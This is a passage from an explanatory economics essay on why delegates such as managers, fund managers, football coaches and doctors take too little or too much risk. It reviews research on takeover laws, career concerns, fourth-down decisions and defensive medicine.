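| Close a plant that is certain to lose money | Refuses | Accepts |
| Buy a steady business in another industry | Refuses | Accepts |
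| Develop a new product that may fail | Refuses | Refuses |

A shortage of new products is therefore weak evidence of why managers hold back. Gormley explains in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that the difference between laziness and risk aversion matters because the usual remedy for laziness, giving managers more shares, makes a risk-averse manager even more cautious. A manager who keeps a hopeless factory open is not timid in the sense used here, because closing it would involve no risk that shareholders want the manager to take.

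### What protected managers did

In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against the wishes of its managers and usually replaces them. Under the best-known laws, called business combination laws, a bidder who had bought a large block of shares had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had approved beforehand. Bidders often needed to sell assets to repay the money they had borrowed for the purchase. If the laws worked, managers had less to fear from displeasing shareholders, and researchers could study how they behaved as a result.

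These laws apply to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories are. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used this to compare factories in the same local economy whose managers had different protection. For example, one New York factory might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and another to a company incorporated in California. Only the Delaware company's managers would gain protection. If wages rose by 3% at the first factory and by 2% at the second, the estimated effect of the law would be 1 percentage point. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this difference-in-differences comparison with about 224,000 yearly observations of manufacturing plants.

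After the laws passed, wages at protected companies rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. The share of plants that a company closed or sold each year fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 9%, and the share it opened or bought also fell by about 2 points, from an average of 6 or 7%. Productivity and the return on capital declined. Although the companies hired more head-office staff, they did not grow, which counts against the common idea that managers left to themselves build empires.

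The fall in plant closures is the strongest evidence for the quiet life, because fear of risk would not normally stop a manager from closing a bad factory. Higher wages also fit, if managers were paying more to avoid conflict with their workers. The fall in plant openings fits either the quiet life or fear of risk. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no increase in diversification, though managers who mainly wanted safety would be expected to diversify more. They admit that managers who worried about revealing their ability might behave in similar ways.

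*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa 2014; final version 2016) examined the same laws and reached a different conclusion. The share prices of protected firms became about 5% less volatile, and the firms held 13% more cash. A lazy manager might produce both results by starting fewer risky projects, but these firms also made 27% more acquisitions, which take a great deal of work. Two-thirds of the extra deals were in new industries, and after the laws, acquiring firms' share prices fell by an average of 1.2% around deal announcements. The increase in acquisitions was small in absolute terms, at about one more per firm every 37 years.

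The increase came from firms with above-average debt and weak cash flow. An empire-builder would expand most easily with plenty of cash and little debt, so this pattern suggests that managers were trying to make their firms safer. Diversifying acquisitions increased only where managers owned an above-average share of the firm, and most where the chief executive was under 55 and had a longer career to protect. Firms with little debt or little managerial ownership became less profitable, which Gormley and Matsa read as a sign of the quiet life. They conclude that both motives exist and that a firm's finances affect which one matters more.

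This does not fully reconcile the two studies, because their findings conflict on acquisitions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected companies built and bought fewer plants, while Gormley and Matsa found that protected companies made more acquisitions. Bertrand and Mullainathan's detailed data covered only manufacturing plants, whereas Gormley and Matsa counted purchases of whole companies in any industry, which may explain part of the difference. Gormley and Matsa argue that earlier work missed the increase because of its statistical methods, which included controlling for things that the laws themselves might have changed.

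### Whether the laws protected anyone

Both studies assume that the laws gave managers protection they did not already have. Many legal scholars doubt this because companies already had a stronger defence, the poison pill, which gives new rights to every shareholder except a hostile bidder. Those rights dilute the bidder's stake and make the takeover prohibitively expensive. The highest court in Delaware, where more than half of America's public companies are incorporated, approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. A board can adopt a pill in a day, so even a company without one has what lawyers call a shadow pill, and a further law may add no protection.

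According to Baker's *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (2025), Catan and Kahan made the fullest version of this argument in 2016. They also repeated three influential studies, corrected what they saw as errors in the data or the design, and found that the results were no longer statistically significant. One common error was to use a company's latest state of incorporation for every year, though some companies had reincorporated in another state.

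Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accept part of the criticism. They argue that a law's effect depends on the state's other takeover laws, the defences a company already has and recent court decisions. Some companies also lobbied for the laws that protected them, so the laws were hardly an outside event for those companies. Many earlier findings changed once Karpoff and Wittry took these facts into account. But they reject the claim that the laws were redundant, because using a poison pill can harm managers and directors, so its availability need not deter every bidder. Some effects of business combination laws also remained after their corrections.

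Gormley and Matsa had anticipated several of these objections. They used historical records of where companies were incorporated, and their results held when they left out companies that had lobbied, left out Delaware, or controlled for other laws and court rulings. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite studies in which share prices fell by about 0.5% when states introduced such laws, which suggests that investors expected the laws to matter. But in their own results, plant openings at the affected companies were unusually high in the year before a law passed, so these companies may not have been following the same trend as the rest.

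A newer objection is that the usual calculation partly compares companies that have just gained protection with companies that gained it earlier, because states passed the laws in different years. Suppose a law raises companies' cash holdings by 10 in its first year, and they fall by 5 in the second. If another state passes the law a year later, its companies gain 10 while the earlier ones lose 5, so the comparison gives an effect of 15. If the effect grew over time instead, the comparison would understate it. Baker reanalysed Karpoff and Wittry's data with methods that avoid this problem and found little sign that the laws had any reliable effect. Baker's listed outcomes include profitability, capital spending and debt, but not the diversifying acquisitions that Gormley and Matsa's argument relies on.

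Another reason for doubt is that so many papers have used the same laws. Karpoff and Wittry counted 81. If each had tested a single outcome that the laws did not affect, about four would still have reported an effect by chance, at the usual 5% threshold. Some researchers now prefer to study a different set of laws, which confirmed that companies may use poison pills. *Shadow pills, visible pill policy, and firm value* (2026) treats these laws as strengthening both the pills that companies have adopted and those they could adopt.

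This dispute weakens the evidence for the quiet life more than the evidence that managers fear risk. Bertrand and Mullainathan's evidence depends entirely on the takeover laws. The carcinogen study does not use those laws as its source of risk, and it avoids the problem of staggered dates by comparing affected firms only with firms that had no exposure to a newly listed chemical. It is therefore better evidence that managers will spend shareholders' money to make their own positions safer.

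### Middle managers with one project

A chief executive at least oversees many projects, and successes can make up for failures. A manager further down may run only one or two, and a bonus or promotion may depend on how they turn out. Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman (2020) argue that companies lose a lot of money in this way, in an article quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?*

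In a 2012 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,500 managers to imagine investing $100 million in a project that would either return $400 million over three years or lose everything. It then asked for the highest chance of loss they would accept. A risk-neutral person would accept up to 75%, where the project breaks even on average. The managers would typically accept only 18%, where the average profit is $228 million. Just 9% would accept a 40% chance of loss or more.

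Suppose ten managers in a large company could each start such a project, with a 50% chance of loss and outcomes independent of one another. Each project would earn $100 million on average, but a manager who gave the typical answer would refuse it. If all ten went ahead, the company would earn $1 billion on average, and it would lose money only if fewer than three projects succeeded, which has a probability of about 5%. The company is diversified across its projects as a shareholder is across companies, but it loses this advantage when each manager decides as if there were only one project.

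The managers were just as cautious when the survey reduced the investment to $10 million and the return to $40 million. Danger to the company cannot easily explain this, because a $10 million loss is much easier to survive. The managers may have been thinking of their own records, which a failure of either size would damage. Or they may have been making a mistake. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) argues that people often treat risk aversion as a preference when it is an error they could correct by considering their decisions together rather than one at a time. Better incentives would help if managers are worried about their records, but might do little to correct a mistake.

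Lovallo and colleagues also estimated the cost at one successful company. They compared the investments its managers made in a year with those that would have suited the chief executive's attitude to risk, and concluded that the company could have performed 32% better. The estimate covers only one company and treats the chief executive's attitude as the right one. Chief executives are undiversified too, so shareholders might want the company to take even more risk.

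The survey asked about hypothetical projects, so it cannot show how often managers refuse good projects at work. Respondents had nothing to gain or lose, and some may have given the answer that sounded responsible. The question also gave exact odds, whereas real managers receive forecasts, often from colleagues who want the project approved. A manager who has learned to distrust such forecasts may demand a wide margin of safety out of habit, and Rasmusen's example showed that some margin is sensible when estimates contain errors. The survey also cannot separate a manager's own dislike of risk from concern about how a boss would react. Researchers would have to change how a company judges its managers and then watch which real projects they propose to separate the two.

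## Career concerns and risk-taking

A manager whose current pay is fixed may still worry about their record, because future employers will judge them by it. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the effect of today's results on a delegate's reputation and future pay. In 1980 Eugene Fama argued that career concerns would often be enough to make managers act efficiently, since a manager who did badly would lose value in the labour market.

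Bengt Holmström put this idea into a formal model in 1982 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. For example, as Chevalier and Ellison (1999) note in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, managers may work too hard when young and slack off when old. Holmström thought that reputation caused the problem with risk-taking. Without reputational concerns, a large firm could pay a fixed salary and ask the manager to choose the best projects, and the manager would have no reason to refuse. But rival firms will bid for a manager who looks talented, so the salary cannot stay fixed, and each project affects the manager's later pay.

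### Projects as tests of ability

Part of a manager's talent is finding investments that succeed, so the result of each investment is evidence of how talented the manager is. Suppose employers think a delegate has a 0.5 probability of being talented. This probability is the delegate's reputation. A project succeeds 80% of the time if the delegate is talented and 20% of the time if not, so it succeeds half the time overall. Success raises the delegate's reputation to 0.8 and failure lowers it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5.

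Whether the delegate wants the project depends on how employers use reputation. If the firm dismisses anyone whose reputation falls below 0.4, the project brings a 50% chance of losing the job and no benefit, so the delegate avoids it. If the firm instead promotes anyone above 0.7 and dismisses nobody, the project brings a 50% chance of promotion and no risk of dismissal, so the delegate seeks it. Englmaier, Filipi and Singh (2010), in *Incentives, Reputation and the Allocation of Authority*, similarly find, in a more general model, that managers take informative risks when they would gain more from a better reputation than they would lose from a worse one, and otherwise play safe.

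Neither delegate considers the principal's profit. The one who fears dismissal would refuse the project even if success earned the principal 100 and failure cost 10, and the one who hopes for promotion would accept it even if those amounts were swapped.

A project that depends mostly on luck poses less of a threat to a delegate's reputation. If it succeeds 55% of the time for a talented delegate and 45% for anyone else, a reputation of 0.5 rises only to 0.55 after a success and falls only to 0.45 after a failure. A delegate who fears dismissal can safely accept such a project, however much money is at stake. The manager in Holmström's model likewise prefers projects that could fail for reasons unrelated to talent.

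If pay rises in proportion to reputation, a risk-neutral delegate has no preference. A delegate with the square-root utility used earlier would value the first project the same as a guaranteed reputation of 0.45, and would refuse it. This delegate would be cautious even without shares in the firm, because future pay is already at risk.

Holmström found that even a risk-neutral delegate may refuse good projects if nobody else can check how good the projects are. Suppose a project succeeds with probability s if the delegate is talented and with probability 0.5 otherwise. Only the delegate knows s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal gains 1 from success and loses 1 from failure, so the principal wants the project whenever s is above 0.5.

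Employers who expect the delegate to follow this rule will assume s averages 0.75 for the projects that go ahead. If s is really 0.6, success is less likely than they think, and the delegate's reputation will fall from 0.5 to 0.48 on average. The delegate therefore refuses any project with s below 0.75. But once employers realise this, they expect an average of 0.875, and the delegate refuses everything below that too. This repeats until the delegate accepts nothing. This is an extreme result, and a delegate who also had a stake in the profits would still accept the best projects.

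### Delegates who know their own ability

Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, shows that Holmström's argument for timidity depends on two assumptions. Delegates must know no more about their own ability than employers do, and further gains in reputation must not become more valuable as reputation rises. The second assumption fails for a delegate hoping for promotion. The effect is even stronger when the first fails, because delegates who know their own ability always take too much risk in Chen's model.

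This happens because the choice of project is evidence of talent. Talented delegates are more likely to succeed with a risky project, so they choose one more often, and employers start to treat a safe choice as a sign of weakness. Suppose half of all delegates are talented, and that talented delegates choose the risky project 80% of the time and fail in 40% of those cases, while others choose it 30% of the time and fail in 60% of those cases. A delegate's reputation, meaning the probability employers assign to the delegate being talented, is then 0.22 after a safe choice but 0.64 after a risky project that fails.

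Chen gives the examples of an attorney who goes to trial instead of settling and a doctor who operates instead of prescribing a drug. Each may be taking the riskier course to show confidence. Chen thinks Holmström's assumption best suits organisations that monitor their employees closely. Self-employed people and those with long experience are more likely to know things about their ability that the market does not.

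In *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* (Caruana and Celentani, 2002), managers learn their own ability after they start work. Those with a poor initial reputation invest too much, those with a middling one invest too little, and those with a high one invest efficiently. Pay that depends on results only partly corrects these errors.

### Whether pay can fall

How reputation affects risk-taking also depends on how easily an employer can cut pay. Suppose the delegate in the first example earns 50 and would be worth 80 to an employer after a success and 20 after a failure.

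| | Pay after success | Pay after failure | Average pay | Risk-neutral delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay follows reputation | 80 | 20 | 50 | Is indifferent |
| Pay can rise but not fall | 80 | 50 | 65 | Seeks the project |
| Pay falls in full but rises only a third as much | 60 | 20 | 40 | Avoids the project |

*Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa, 1986) studies the case where pay can rise but not fall. Managers dislike the risk of a pay cut, so it makes sense for the firm to insure them against it. But the firm has to raise their pay after a success, or a rival will hire them. The wage therefore works like an option on the manager's market value, and the manager wants to invest too much.

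In the example, the firm pays 80 to a manager worth 80, or 50 to a manager worth only 20. Each test of the manager's ability costs the firm 15 on average, so it should refuse any project expected to earn less than that. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa conclude that firms will often ration capital, and that rationing works better than letting managers invest as much as they like at a set price. In the paper's 1984 version, managers can hide a project but cannot lie about its returns, and the firm accepts fewer projects than its cost of capital would justify. This may be another reason for the high hurdle rates that Rasmusen discussed, which may look timid but restrain managers who are too eager to invest.

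*A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) studies the opposite case, where pay falls more easily than it rises. Outsiders often see little of what a middle manager does. A procurement manager can prove what prices they negotiated, but not how reliable their relationships with suppliers are. After a poor performance, the employer will no longer pay the old wage, so the manager must accept a cut or leave for a worse job. After a good one, other firms do not know that the manager is worth more, so the manager can bargain for only part of that added value. Even a risk-neutral manager at a risk-neutral firm will then avoid risky projects.

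In Stratton's model, managers avoid choices that would reveal information about their ability. They prefer bonds to shares, existing programmes to new ones, and projects where nobody can tell who was responsible. A fixed wage under a long-term contract could remove these preferences, but only if the manager also promised not to leave.

Stratton argues that private information about performance can explain why firms become more cautious as they grow, because it may be a bigger problem in large firms. A manager's fear for their own wealth does not explain this, since the owner of a small firm also has much of their wealth and career tied up in it.

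A related paper, *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026), derives the same asymmetry from a shortage of outside job offers. Suppose results depend equally on ability and luck, and a worker has a 40% chance of an outside offer next year. A result 10 below expectations then lowers next year's pay by 5, because the employer can threaten dismissal. A result 10 above expectations raises pay by 5 only if an offer arrives, which averages out to a raise of 2. A gamble with even odds of these two results therefore lowers pay by 1.5 on average, so the worker would rather produce a certain 2 below expectations, which lowers it by only 1.

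In this model, workers who are secure in their jobs take close to the right amount of risk but put in too little effort, while insecure workers try hard and avoid risk. The asymmetry disappears if employer and worker bargain over pay from scratch each year, because a worker without an outside offer then bears the same share of a fall as they receive of a rise. Stratton thinks most ongoing jobs do not work this way, since last year's wage usually stays the same unless someone has a credible reason to change it.

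### Following the herd

Delegates can also protect their reputations by copying one another. Chevalier and Ellison summarise a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which smart managers tend to receive the same information while others receive only noise. Suppose each of two managers has an even chance of being smart, smart managers always get the same information, and the others get a coin toss. The first manager invests, but the second manager's information suggests not investing. Acting on it would reveal the disagreement to everyone and lower the probability that the second manager is smart from 50% to 33%, so the second manager ignores the information and invests too.

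Following others is not always cautious. A fund manager who joins them in buying overpriced shares may be taking a risk that an informed client would refuse.

*Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) gives another reason managers stick with convention. Employers can compare a manager who follows the industry standard with many others who faced the same luck, but they have no benchmark for an innovator. If a bad enough assessment would cost them their job, average managers may prefer the standard because it lets employers assess them more accurately. Most managers may therefore reject innovations that offer a better chance of exceeding any given result. Very good and very bad managers are more likely to depart from the standard.

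Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole made a different prediction in 1996. In their model, managers know how good their information is, so young managers act boldly to show confidence in it, while older ones become reluctant to change course. So theory alone does not settle whether young managers will be too timid or too reckless.

### Fund managers

Chevalier and Ellison studied 453 managers of American stock funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted managers as terminated if they lost a fund and did not move on to manage more money elsewhere. This happened in 15.5% of cases each year, though some of these managers probably left by choice. A return 10 percentage points below average raised the probability of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger.

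For managers under 45, the penalty for bad results was also much larger than the reward for good ones. Each percentage point by which a fund trailed the market, after adjusting for risk, raised the probability of termination by 1.72 points, while each point by which it beat the market lowered the probability by only 0.32. A gamble with equal odds of trailing or beating the market by 10 points would therefore have raised a young manager's chance of losing the job by 7 points on average. Among older managers, the two effects did not differ significantly.

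Fund companies also seem to have punished young managers for investing differently from the norm. A 35-year-old manager whose mix of industries was one standard deviation further from the norm was 4.5 percentage points more likely to be terminated when the fund trailed the market. The increase was about 2 points when the fund did well, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. Jeff Vinik, who managed Fidelity's large Magellan fund, was heavily criticized for concentrating on technology shares in 1995, even though the fund did better than 80% of growth funds that year.

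Managers behaved much as one would expect from these incentives. Those ten years older than average held about 7% more idiosyncratic risk, while those ten years younger kept their mix of industries about 11% closer to that of similar funds. These results fit the herding models better than Prendergast and Stole's model. However, the older managers had survived in the industry and may always have been bolder. Chevalier and Ellison also could not see the managers' pay contracts.

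It is also unclear whether the younger managers were too timid. Their caution would have hurt investors only if bolder choices had offered better returns, and in separate work Chevalier and Ellison found weak evidence that younger managers performed better.

Fund companies also have reputations to protect, because investors move money towards funds that have done well. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how investors responded to returns between 1982 and 1992. Investors responded more strongly to some differences in returns than to others, so a fund could attract more money by raising or lowering its risk late in the year, depending on its results so far. Chevalier and Ellison compared funds' holdings in September and December and found that funds changed their risk in the direction these incentives favored.

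According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, before 2000 funds with poor results took more risk towards the end of the year, but afterwards they did not. Risk-taking fell as the relationship between a fund's returns and the new money it attracted became less convex, so that funds gained less from a wide spread of results. This makes it more likely that the incentive caused the earlier behaviour.

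A later study of individual managers, *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk-Taking*, found evidence that managers well ahead of or well behind their peers tended to take more risk than those in the middle. Those well ahead had little fear of dismissal, while those well behind may have had little left to protect. The study's model predicts that, other things equal, managers take less risk when their jobs are less safe.

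### Fourth down in American football

Researchers can estimate the odds behind a football coach's decision much better than those behind a fund manager's. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On fourth down it can kick, either to send the ball far downfield or to try for a field goal worth three points. It can also "go for it" by using the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

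Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, asked whether professional teams make this choice to give themselves the best chance of winning. The 2005 version uses 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons. Romer estimated how many points having the ball was worth at each place on the field, considering only the first quarter, when teams have little reason to care about anything except average points. Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances of success from similar plays on third down.

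The clearest case arises two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain to earn three points, while going for a touchdown has about a 43% chance of earning seven, so both are worth about three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponent next to its own goal line, whereas after any score the opponent receives a kickoff and usually starts from a much better position. Given this difference, a team should go for the touchdown if its chance of success is above about 18%, far below the actual 43%. Kicking lowers the probability of winning the game by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for one play. Teams in the sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

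Teams were too conservative everywhere on the field. Romer considered several explanations that might have justified the coaches' choices, including sensible risk aversion, information that only the coaches had, and concern about momentum, and found that none of them changed the main result. If a team's owner mostly wants to win, these coaches were timid in the strict sense. Timidity in this sense is harder to establish for the fund managers.

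It is less clear why they were timid. Romer suggests that coaches may have wanted something besides winning, or may have failed to work out the best choice. Career concerns would fit the first possibility. Coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than 20% of them lost or left their jobs each year. When a coach goes for it and fails, everyone can see that he made an unusual decision, since nearly every other coach would have kicked. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* quotes the view that going for it may be excellent strategy but is "a risky career move". It also describes Kevin Kelley, an Arkansas high-school coach whose team went years without punting and whose success protected him. But Romer did not compare coaches with secure and insecure jobs, so the study does not show that fear of dismissal caused the kicking.

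NFL coaches eventually began going for it on fourth down more often. Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) reports 456 attempts in the 2004 season, 451 in 2014 and 766 in 2024. Adjusted for the longer season, attempts rose about 60% from 2014 to 2024, and the success rate rose from 46% to 57%.

Romer's findings had therefore been public for years before teams acted on them. Coaches' fear of standing out could explain the delay, since going for it becomes safer for a coach's reputation once others do it. But coaches and owners may also have been slow to believe the statistics, and counting attempts can't distinguish between these explanations. The counts also include desperate attempts by losing teams late in a game, which Romer left out.

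Punting has declined too. With one week of the 2025 season left, teams were averaging a record low of 3.54 punts per game, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. Bolder coaching is only part of the reason. A new kickoff rule also reduced the need to punt, as did changes to kicking balls that have helped teams score from longer distances.

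## Defensive medicine

Patients who are harmed can sue their doctors, so a doctor choosing a treatment may also think about how the choice would look in court. In *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common*, Chan gives a common definition of defensive medicine: care that departs from sound medical practice mainly because of worries about liability.

Defensive medicine takes two forms. Assurance means ordering tests, referrals or procedures that the patient doesn't need, so that nobody can later accuse the doctor of missing something. Avoidance means turning away risky patients or refusing to perform risky procedures. According to *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine*, assurance mostly affects low-risk patients and avoidance mostly affects high-risk ones. Defensive medicine can therefore deprive the patients who most need care while overtreating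 those who need little.

Both forms can be timid, since a doctor may order a needless scan to avoid the small risk of leaving it out, and a surgeon may turn a patient away to avoid the risk of operating. But a needless scan does not prove that the doctor feared a lawsuit. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black (2017), in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*, point out that doctors also order tests of little value because they earn fees from them, patients ask for them, they want to be thorough, or other doctors nearby do the same.

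### Who pays for a needless scan

Suppose a patient with a headache has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a bleed in the brain. A scan would cost the insurer $500 and would certainly find a bleed if there was one. Finding it would be worth $400,000 to the patient, so the scan is worth $200 on average, less than it costs. But if the doctor skips the scan and the patient does have a bleed, there is a one in four chance of a lawsuit that costs the doctor $80,000 in lost time, stress and reputation. Skipping the scan therefore costs the doctor an average of $10 per patient. Since the insurer pays for the scan, the doctor orders it to avoid that $10 loss.

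If the chance of a bleed were 1 in 500, the scan would be worth $800 and the doctor should order it. Fear of a lawsuit would then lead to the right choice, as it is supposed to under malpractice law. A doctor who earned a $30 fee for each scan would gain from ordering it even if nobody could sue.

The patient may also want the scan. If a test is worth $200 to a patient who pays only $20 of its $500 cost, the patient gains from having it, leaving aside radiation and false alarms. Here the doctor is too timid for the people who share the cost through their insurance premiums, but not for the patient.

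Doctors worry a lot about lawsuits even though they are insured. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, explain that claims seldom exceed a doctor's coverage, and that premiums depend on specialty and area, not on the doctor's own record. But insurance does not cover the time, the distress or the damage to a doctor's reputation. Any payment to settle a claim also goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. Doctors should therefore care more about whether a patient sues than about how much a court might award. Much of the burden of being sued falls on doctors who never have to pay. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, 31% of American physicians have been sued for malpractice during their careers, and more than 70% of these suits led to no payment.

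### More treatment or less

A doctor can harm a patient by doing the wrong thing (an error of commission) or by failing to do the right thing (an error of omission). A doctor who mainly fears lawsuits over omissions will tend to do more, and one who mainly fears them over commissions will tend to do less.

Currie and MacLeod model a doctor's choice of whether to perform a procedure. The doctor's payoff from each option is B − αH, where B is what the doctor gains from it (including fees and the satisfaction of helping, minus effort), α is the probability of an error, and H is the expected legal cost of an error. They show that if a law raises H equally for both options, doctors will perform fewer procedures if errors are more likely with the procedure than without it, and more if errors are less likely with it.

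Suppose a surgeon can operate or wait. In the first case below, operating brings in an extra $800 but has a 4% chance of error, compared with 2% for waiting. In the second, operating costs the surgeon $800 in extra effort but has a 2% chance of error, compared with 4% for waiting.

| | Legal cost of an error | Payoff from operating | Payoff from waiting | Surgeon's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating is riskier | $50,000 | −$1,200 | −$1,000 | Wait |
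| Operating is riskier | $25,000 | −$200 | −$500 | Operate |
| Waiting is riskier | $50,000 | −$1,800 | −$2,000 | Operate |
| Waiting is riskier | $25,000 | −$1,300 | −$1,000 | Wait |

Halving the legal cost leads to more surgery in the first case and less in the second. In the first case, fear of a lawsuit was holding the surgeon back from a profitable operation. Childbirth may fit the first case, because American doctors earned roughly twice as much for a caesarean section as for a normal delivery.

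Turning a patient away can remove a surgeon's malpractice risk. To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, and a surgeon who never accepts a patient usually owes them none. The patient may then have to find another surgeon or go without the operation.

### Doing what colleagues do

American malpractice law requires negligence, so doctors have to pay only if their care fell below a professional standard. Courts have traditionally based this standard on customary practice, which makes it legally safer for doctors to do what their colleagues do.

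Suppose that in the headache example a missed bleed leads to a lawsuit 45% of the time if most colleagues would have ordered the scan, but only 5% of the time if they would have skipped it. The average legal cost of skipping the scan is $18 in the first case and $2 in the second. If ordering it takes $5 worth of the doctor's time, the doctor will do what most colleagues do, much as a football coach kicks on fourth down because every other coach would. Either habit can sustain itself, whether or not it is good for patients. A needless test can become part of the legal standard because enough worried doctors order it.

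Custom does not settle every malpractice case. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American and German law have both moved towards asking what a competent doctor would do in the circumstances. Doctors seem to respond when the standard changes. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2016 study by Frakes and Jena, which found that after states changed their malpractice standards, preventable complications in childbirth fell in areas with poor care but did not detectably change in areas with better care.

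### What doctors report

In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties at high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. Fox News reported that 93% said they practised defensive medicine and that 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals. Several large insurers had recently left the state and premiums had risen sharply, so these doctors had unusual reason to worry about lawsuits. They also had reason to tell lawmakers how much harm lawsuits were doing.

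Surveys elsewhere have found lower but still high rates of defensive medicine. Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues (2012), in *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, surveyed 889 specialists in eight fields, and 60% said they practised it. Only 25% had ever been sued, but 40% saw every patient as a potential lawsuit. A review cited in *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* puts the worldwide figure at about three-quarters of physicians.

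These percentages count doctors, so one who orders a needless scan once a year counts the same as one who orders one every day. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites research in which 28% of individual orders were judged at least partly defensive. These orders accounted for only 13% of costs.

Estimates of the total cost have varied widely. The Fiscal Times' *How Much Does Fear Malpractice Lawsuits Drive Health Care Costs* (2018) mentions a claim that defensive medicine took up as much as 26% of American health spending, though it says few took the claim seriously. RevCycleIntelligence reports that in 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected an aggressive package of legal reforms to save only 0.3% by reducing defensive medicine.

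### What happened when the law changed

Researchers can avoid relying on doctors' own accounts by studying what doctors did when their legal risk changed. Many American states have limited malpractice awards, often by capping damages for pain and suffering. Kessler and McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) studied elderly Medicare patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced liability lowered medical spending by 5 to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. If patients do equally well with less care, some of the earlier care was probably unnecessary.

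However, Medicare changed how it paid hospitals in 1984, which may explain part of the fall. Moghtaderi and colleagues describe a later Congressional Budget Office analysis in which hospital spending fell by 5.2% after reforms. When the office controlled for hospital prices before the payment change, the estimate shrank to 1.6% and could have been due to chance.

Currie and MacLeod studied births between 1989 and 2001 in states that changed their laws. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the caesarean rate by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Other reforms limited joint and several liability, which lets a patient collect all the damages from one of several defendants, often the hospital, even if that defendant was only slightly at fault. After these reforms, a patient could do this only if the defendant was at least half responsible. Currie and MacLeod argue that this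 ties doctors' legal risk more closely to their own mistakes, so it should have the opposite effects from a cap. Caesareans did fall by 7%, and preventable complications by 13%.

Neither kind of reform affected complications that doctors can rarely prevent, such as breech births. This supports the view that the law changed how much care doctors took. The reforms also had no effect on Apgar scores, which measure a baby's condition at birth. But caesareans carry risks for mothers, including infection and reduced fertility, so the extra operations may still have done harm.

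Other researchers have not consistently confirmed these results. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed over 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and counted ten findings that reforms reduced intensive procedures in childbirth, ten that reforms increased them and 30 that showed no clear effect.

Caps only partly reduce legal risk. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's study of patients who could not sue at all. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue for malpractice over care from military doctors on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Retired members and the families of active-duty members can sue in either case.

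Frakes and Gruber used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 to make a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one in the research on takeover laws. They measured the difference between care on and off base for active-duty patients, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. They also studied base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals where they could sue.

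With either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, though they did not regard this as conclusive. Their study is probably the best evidence that assurance exists, because it compares doctors facing some legal risk with doctors facing none. But active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary. The effect might differ among doctors who earn a fee for each service. Frakes (2015) presents evidence that the amount of defensive medicine depends on how strongly doctors' pay encourages excessive care.

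Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber found more caesareans, not fewer, under military immunity, which agrees with Currie and MacLeod's finding on damages caps. Many military doctors don't earn fees, so fees may not explain the increase. Another possible reason is that a caesarean can take less time than a long labour.

Moghtaderi and colleagues also found that lowering legal risk could increase testing. They followed about 2 million Medicare patients a year and compared nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005 with 20 states that had no caps. After the caps, heart stress tests and other scans increased by about 4 to 6%, although the increase in other scans was less certain. Spending on physicians' services rose by 2 to 4%. Invasive heart procedures did not increase and probably fell. The caps had no detectable effect on deaths.

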